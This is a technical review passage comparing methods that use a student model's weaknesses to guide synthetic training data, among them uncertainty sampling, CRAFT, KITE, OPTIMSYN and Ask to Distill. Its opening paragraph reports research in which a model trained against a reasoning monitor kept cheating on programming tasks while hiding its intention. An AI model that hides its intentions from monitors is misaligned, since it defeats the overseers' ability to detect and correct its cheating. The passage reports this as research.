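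Training a model to produce good-looking reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its intention. To avoid this, OpenAI hid the reasoning from the judge during the reinforcement-learning stage of deliberative alignment.

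A developer can test for some hidden influences by changing the prompt. If the teacher's answer changes when the developer reorders the options or removes a hint, the teacher probably didn't reach its original answer through the reasoning it gave. This test takes a few extra calls per question and detects only influences the developer thought to vary.

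## Does guidance from the student beat generating data once?

A student's answers can show what it lacks, but collecting and scoring them takes compute, often over several rounds. In static generation, the teacher instead generates the whole dataset without reference to the student. To test whether guidance is worth the extra compute, researchers have to use the same teacher, seeds and number of examples for both approaches.

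### Equal budgets on four reasoning tasks

Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* with four small chat models, each trained for a different dataset: Mistral-7B for GSM8K, Llama-3-8B for the three easiest levels of MATH, Qwen1.5-7B for the true-or-false logic puzzles of ProntoQA, and Qwen2.5-7B for the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers using arithmetic to make 24.

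In each round, the student answered the seed questions and a selection rule picked 1,000 of them. The teacher, usually GPT-4o, wrote a new question based on each and answered it step by step. The researchers added the new examples to those from earlier rounds and retrained the student from its original state. As a control, they picked the seeds at random, which amounts to static generation because the student has no effect on the data.

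The rule that won most often picked the questions on which the student was least certain. If $\hat{y}$ is the student's own answer to question $x$ and $|\hat{y}|$ its length in tokens, the score is

$$u(x) = -\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|} \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x),$$

the student's average loss on what it has just written. If the student gives every token of one answer a probability of 0.9 and every token of another 0.6, the scores are 0.11 and 0.51, so the rule prefers the second question. It needs neither a correct answer nor another model.

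Random selection needed 33% to 100% more examples to match the best guided rule, so guidance saved 25% to 50% of the teacher's examples. This slightly overstates the benefit, because the best rule differed between datasets and a developer wouldn't know it in advance.

The experiments also leave some doubt about the ranking of the rules. Kessler and colleagues ran each condition three times and counted one method as better whenever its range of one standard error didn't overlap the other's. Two equally good methods would produce such a gap about one time in six, and more often with only three runs. They also used only one student per dataset, so a difference between datasets could come from either the task or the model.

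On the Game of 24, the guided student reached 85.0%, although its teacher, o3-mini, solved only 22.6% of the puzzles. The teacher could create new puzzles by altering solved ones. Given 13 × 8 − 10 × 8 = 24, for example, it could replace 13 and 8 with 26 and 4, which have the same product. A program then checked the arithmetic. Much of this success probably comes from building puzzles from known solutions, which a developer can also do without guidance from the student.

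### Simple rules and expensive judges

Choosing examples by uncertainty comes from active learning, an older field that studies which examples a learner should ask people to label. Kessler and colleagues compared this method with selection rules designed for language models. One rule used GPT-4o to compare the student's answers with its own and picked the questions the student answered badly. Another, Lion, used the same judgements but took half its seeds from the hard questions and half from the easy ones. A third picked the answers that a reward model scored lowest.

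Selecting by uncertainty worked best overall, and picking hard questions with the GPT-4o judge was somewhat less effective. Neither Lion nor BADGE, a more elaborate active-learning method that selects examples with large and varied gradients, did much better than random selection. The results therefore favour selecting by uncertainty, not active learning in general. On the Game of 24, selecting with the reward model gave worse results than selecting at random, apparently because it scored long answers higher.

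A selected seed only loosely influences the question that the teacher writes from it. Kessler and colleagues found that the student's uncertainty on a seed correlated weakly with its uncertainty on the new question. But across whole datasets, when the median uncertainty of the seeds was higher, the median for the new questions was higher too. Choosing hard seeds can therefore make a dataset harder on average, but it's an imprecise way to correct a particular weakness.

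### Generating data for diagnosed weaknesses

A developer who wants to correct a particular weakness needs a more precise description of it. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtains one from rubrics, which list the requirements a good answer must meet. On a finance question, a rubric can check separately whether the student used the right line of the accounts and whether it calculated the ratio correctly, while a low score alone doesn't show which error it made.

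CRAFT works as follows:

1. The student answers 629 finance or 532 legal prompts, and an LLM judge marks each answer against its rubric. The two sets contain about 20,000 requirements.
2. Another model describes the capability that each requirement tests. The pipeline groups similar descriptions into a tree that runs from broad capabilities to narrow ones.
3. The pipeline calculates the student's pass rate for every group and selects the weakest groups with more than 30 requirements, at whatever level of the tree they occur.
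4. A model writes 40 prompts for each selected group, and a teacher answers them.

Gupta and colleagues compared CRAFT with EvalTree, which builds its tree from whole prompts instead of requirements, and with prompts generated from random seeds. Each method had a target of 1,000 examples and used the same teacher and training settings. The scores are averages over seven legal and six finance benchmarks, none of which supplied data for the diagnosis.

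| Student | Law, random | Law, EvalTree | Law, CRAFT | Finance, random | Finance, EvalTree | Finance, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

CRAFT beat random seeds in all eight comparisons, by an average of 3.1 points. EvalTree beat them in only five, and its average gain over all eight was 0.7 points. Both methods target weaknesses, so identifying what was wrong with an answer seems to help much more than identifying only which kinds of question went badly.

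CRAFT did much worse than random seeds on some tests, which the averages don't show. In finance, Qwen3-8B scored 82.1 on a sentiment test with CRAFT and 71.8 with random seeds, but on TAT-QA, which involves calculations from tables and text, it scored 36.5 with CRAFT and 48.8 with random seeds.

Small differences in the table may also be noise. Gupta and colleagues sampled each trained student's answers repeatedly, but their error estimates don't include variation between training runs. In a separate experiment on how to select groups, what appears to be the same version of CRAFT averaged 50.4 rather than 53.0 in law for Qwen3-4B, which would put it below EvalTree. The finance gains of 8.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 5.9 for Llama-3.1-8B are harder to dismiss as noise.

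CRAFT also gives the prompt-writing model a description of a capability and its place in the tree. The random baseline lacks this information, so part of the gain may come from better instructions. Generating data from randomly chosen groups in the same tree would isolate the effect of targeting weaknesses, but Gupta and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Repeating the diagnosis as the student changes

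KITE, the method in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), repeats the diagnosis in every round. The student writes its own questions, which could reinforce its existing habits. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on its accumulated synthetic data for GSM8K without guidance from the diagnosis, some already strong skills, such as handling money, improved, while weak ones, such as algebra, got worse.

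To build a weakness profile, a language model first labels each training question with the skills it requires. KITE then assumes that the student answers correctly with a probability of 0.9 if it has mastered all those skills and 0.1 if it hasn't. Suppose five questions require only algebra and the student gets two right. If mastery and non-mastery were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it has mastered algebra is now

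$$\frac{0.9^2 \times 0.1^3}{0.9^2 \times 0.1^3 + 0.1^2 \times 0.9^3} = 0.1.$$

With three right answers it would be 0.9. One lucky guess could therefore move algebra off the list of weaknesses, though this is less likely with more questions. Luo and colleagues call the profile a heuristic, not a calibrated measurement.

The student then writes 2,000 questions aimed at its weak skills and answers each one ten times. KITE measures how much these answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to answers with higher probability under the student model. It discards the 20% of questions whose answers agree most and the 20% whose answers agree least, then selects 500 from the rest. GPT-5 mini verifies the answers before training.

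The table gives average accuracy after five rounds on GSM8K, MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. CDS is an earlier method that uses a weakness profile without KITE's uncertainty filter.

| Student | Before training | Human data only | Self-Instruct | CDS | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
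| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 59.2 |

Adding Self-Instruct data made every student worse than training on the human data alone. CDS roughly matched that baseline, and KITE beat it by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Self-Instruct also ran for five rounds, so repetition can't explain KITE's advantage over it. When Luo and colleagues removed the weakness profile from KITE, Llama-3-8B's average fell from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below its starting score.

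These gains are consistent but small. Luo and colleagues consider them most reliable on GSM8K and claim no significant improvement on GPQA, where KITE's lead over human data is one to three questions out of 198.

In a longer experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy kept rising over nine rounds, but by less each time. Song and colleagues' models, which selected among their own answers to a fixed set of questions, stopped improving on GSM8K after two or three rounds. KITE probably keeps improving accuracy for longer because it adds new questions every round and an outside model verifies the answers.

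### Training the question writer

Guidance can also change the instructions the teacher receives. In Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), *OPTIMSYN*, an eight-billion-parameter model reads a source document and writes guidelines for turning it into a question and answer. A much larger teacher, Qwen3-235B, whose parameters stay fixed, follows these guidelines to write the example. Reinforcement learning trains the smaller model with a reward based on the example's estimated influence on the student's loss on a reference set, and a penalty for invalid examples.

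Qwen3-8B-Base scored 57.0 on the history questions in MMLU-Pro after training on these data, compared with 52.8 for WildChat, the best of the existing datasets in the comparison. It also scored 57.0 on the health questions, but training on an existing medical reasoning dataset gave 60.5. The existing datasets came from other sources and had very different sizes, so neither comparison isolates the effect of influence.

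In *Ask to Distill*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the student to write questions for on-policy distillation. In this form of training, the student answers a question and learns from the teacher's next-token probabilities at each point in that answer, so the questions don't need reference answers.

A question is useful for this if the teacher disagrees with the student in a way the student can learn from. Sun and colleagues score each token of the student's answer as

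$$s_t = \min\!\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right) \omega_t,$$

where $\delta_t$ measures the disagreement, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed scale and $\omega_t$ is the probability that the teacher gives to the student's leading candidates for the token. If the disagreement is half the reference level and $\omega_t$ is 0.9, the score is 0.45. If the disagreement is at the reference level but the teacher favours tokens the student would hardly consider, so that $\omega_t$ is 0.1, the score is only 0.1. The reward adds up these scores, with corrections for long answers and repetitive questions.

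Qwen3-1.7B averaged 25.7 on six mathematics tests before training. After distillation, it averaged 41.1 with its own unoptimised questions, 42.1 with Evol-Instruct questions, 43.0 with an existing question bank and 46.2 with the optimised questions. Unoptimised questions therefore produced three-quarters of the total gain, but the remaining five points are substantial given that the teacher scores 48.4. When Sun and colleagues instead filtered real questions by how far the teacher and student disagreed, the average was 44.1, about two points lower than with the optimised questions.

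The basic method measures the student only once, before training, and then generates all the questions together, so guidance doesn't require repeated rounds. But Sun and colleagues' results may not transfer to supervised fine-tuning, because on-policy distillation corrects the student's own mistakes as they occur. On-policy distillation also requires the teacher's probabilities, which developers often can't get from commercial models.

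### The reference set as a proxy

Influence depends on the reference set the developer chooses. Montessori-Instruct, for example, rewarded data that helped the student predict GPT-4's answers, whether or not a user would prefer the result.

Even a reference set with the right kinds of task can have them in the wrong proportions. Suppose 95% of the set is ordinary requests and 5% is questions with false premises. Training on one generated example lowers the student's loss on the ordinary requests by 0.002 and raises it on the false-premise questions by 0.020. The example's influence is 0.95 × 0.002 − 0.05 × 0.020 = 0.0009, which is positive, so the teacher learns to write more examples like it, even though it hurts the student on the rare kind ten times as much as it helps on the common kind.

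A reference set can also be too close to the final test. For medicine, Fan and colleagues measured influence on the official test questions of MedQA, an exam benchmark, and then reported the student's MedQA score. The student didn't train on those questions, but data that helped with them earned a higher reward. The student's improvement on PubMedQA, from 65.9 to 80.7, is better evidence than its MedQA score.

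Supporters of student guidance can reply that a developer can correct a reference set by adding real requests and known failures, while no adjustment to a word-overlap score would make it reflect what users need. They can also test the student on different tasks from those used to find its weaknesses. CRAFT, for example, diagnoses weaknesses from long answers, but its final benchmarks use multiple choice, classification, extraction and numerical answers. Uncertainty sampling needs no reference set, though it can only choose among the seeds it has.

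Influence estimates also have to predict the result of a full training run from local gradients. Fan and colleagues tested this by training students on random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 examples and comparing each subset's influence with the student's accuracy. A fitted curve accounted for 57% of the variation in accuracy for the smaller subsets and 54% for the larger ones. That is a strong result for a proxy, but accuracy levelled off somewhat at the highest influence scores. A generator trained to maximise influence may produce data with scores well above those of the random subsets, where the relationship could be weaker. Montessori-Instruct also estimates influence differently, using a single training step, so these figures don't apply directly to it.

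### Questions that are broken or too hard

A student model can be marked wrong on a question because the reference answer is wrong. Kessler and colleagues also tried selecting the seeds that the student had answered incorrectly, as LLM2LLM does. This worked about as well as the best selection rules on three datasets but much worse than random selection on GSM8K.

They don't establish why, but faulty questions may be part of the reason, since they make up a larger share of the failures as the student improves. Suppose 2% of the seed questions have a wrong answer key and the student always fails these. If it solves 60% of the sound questions, about 5% of its failures come from faulty ones. If it solves 95%, the share rises to 29%. The teacher writes fresh answers to the new questions, so it doesn't copy the wrong keys, but the developer still spends part of the budget on weaknesses the student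 doesn't have.

To avoid wrong answers, Yeo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations*, have a model modify a problem's equations instead of its wording. A solver calculates the answer, and the model then turns the equations into a word problem. The pipeline revises the model's instructions so that it produces problems the student gets wrong, and penalises problems that are hard only because they are very long or badly structured. The solver guarantees a correct answer to the equations, but the model can still misstate them in the word problem. The method is also limited to problems that a solver can handle. Yeo and colleagues train their students with reinforcement learning.

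A question can be correct but far beyond the student. KITE's filter and the factor $\omega_t$ in *Ask to Distill* both address this, but the evidence for KITE's filter is weak. Selecting from the top 60% of the uncertainty range instead of the middle lowered Llama-3-8B's average by only 0.5 points, and selecting from the bottom 60% lowered it by 0.6. In safety training, failures are easier to interpret, because a model that complies with a clearly harmful request has made a mistake whatever the difficulty. This may be one reason DataRx gained from targeting such failures.

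Selecting by uncertainty reduces dependence on answer keys but can miss the student's most consistent errors. A student that always takes the largest coin first will give the wrong answer with confidence. Its loss on that answer is low and its ten samples agree, so uncertainty sampling and KITE's filter would both skip the question. To find such errors, a developer still needs correct answers from a person, a program or a better model.

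### What the guidance costs

The measurements take time even when they add no examples. Fan and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight H200 GPUs (80 GPU-hours) to process 20,000 samples. They used the same trained guideline writer for Qwen students with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so a developer can spread this computation across several similar students.

For KITE, generating questions took about 10% of the running time, selecting them 12% and fine-tuning 78%. Luo and colleagues therefore describe the extra time for guidance as small, since the other synthetic methods in their comparison need the same fine-tuning. However, a developer who used only the human data would train the student once instead of five times and lose less than one point on average.

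Repeated training is also the main source of overlooked computation in Kessler and colleagues' comparison. To build a set of 10,000 examples in ten rounds, they train the student on 1,000 examples, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, which adds up to 55,000 examples for each pass over the data. Matching the result with a static dataset would take between 13,300 and 20,000 examples and one training run. The guided student must also answer the seed questions in every round, which comes to about 75,000 answers with GSM8K's 7,473 seeds.

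Kessler and colleagues assume that the teacher accounts for most of the cost, which is reasonable if it is a large commercial model and the student is small. Uncertainty sampling required the teacher to read and write far fewer tokens than selection with an LLM judge, which needed GPT-4o to answer the seed questions and score the student's answers as well as write the new data. If the teacher is a small open model on the developer's own computers, writing twice as many examples may cost less than retraining the student nine more times.
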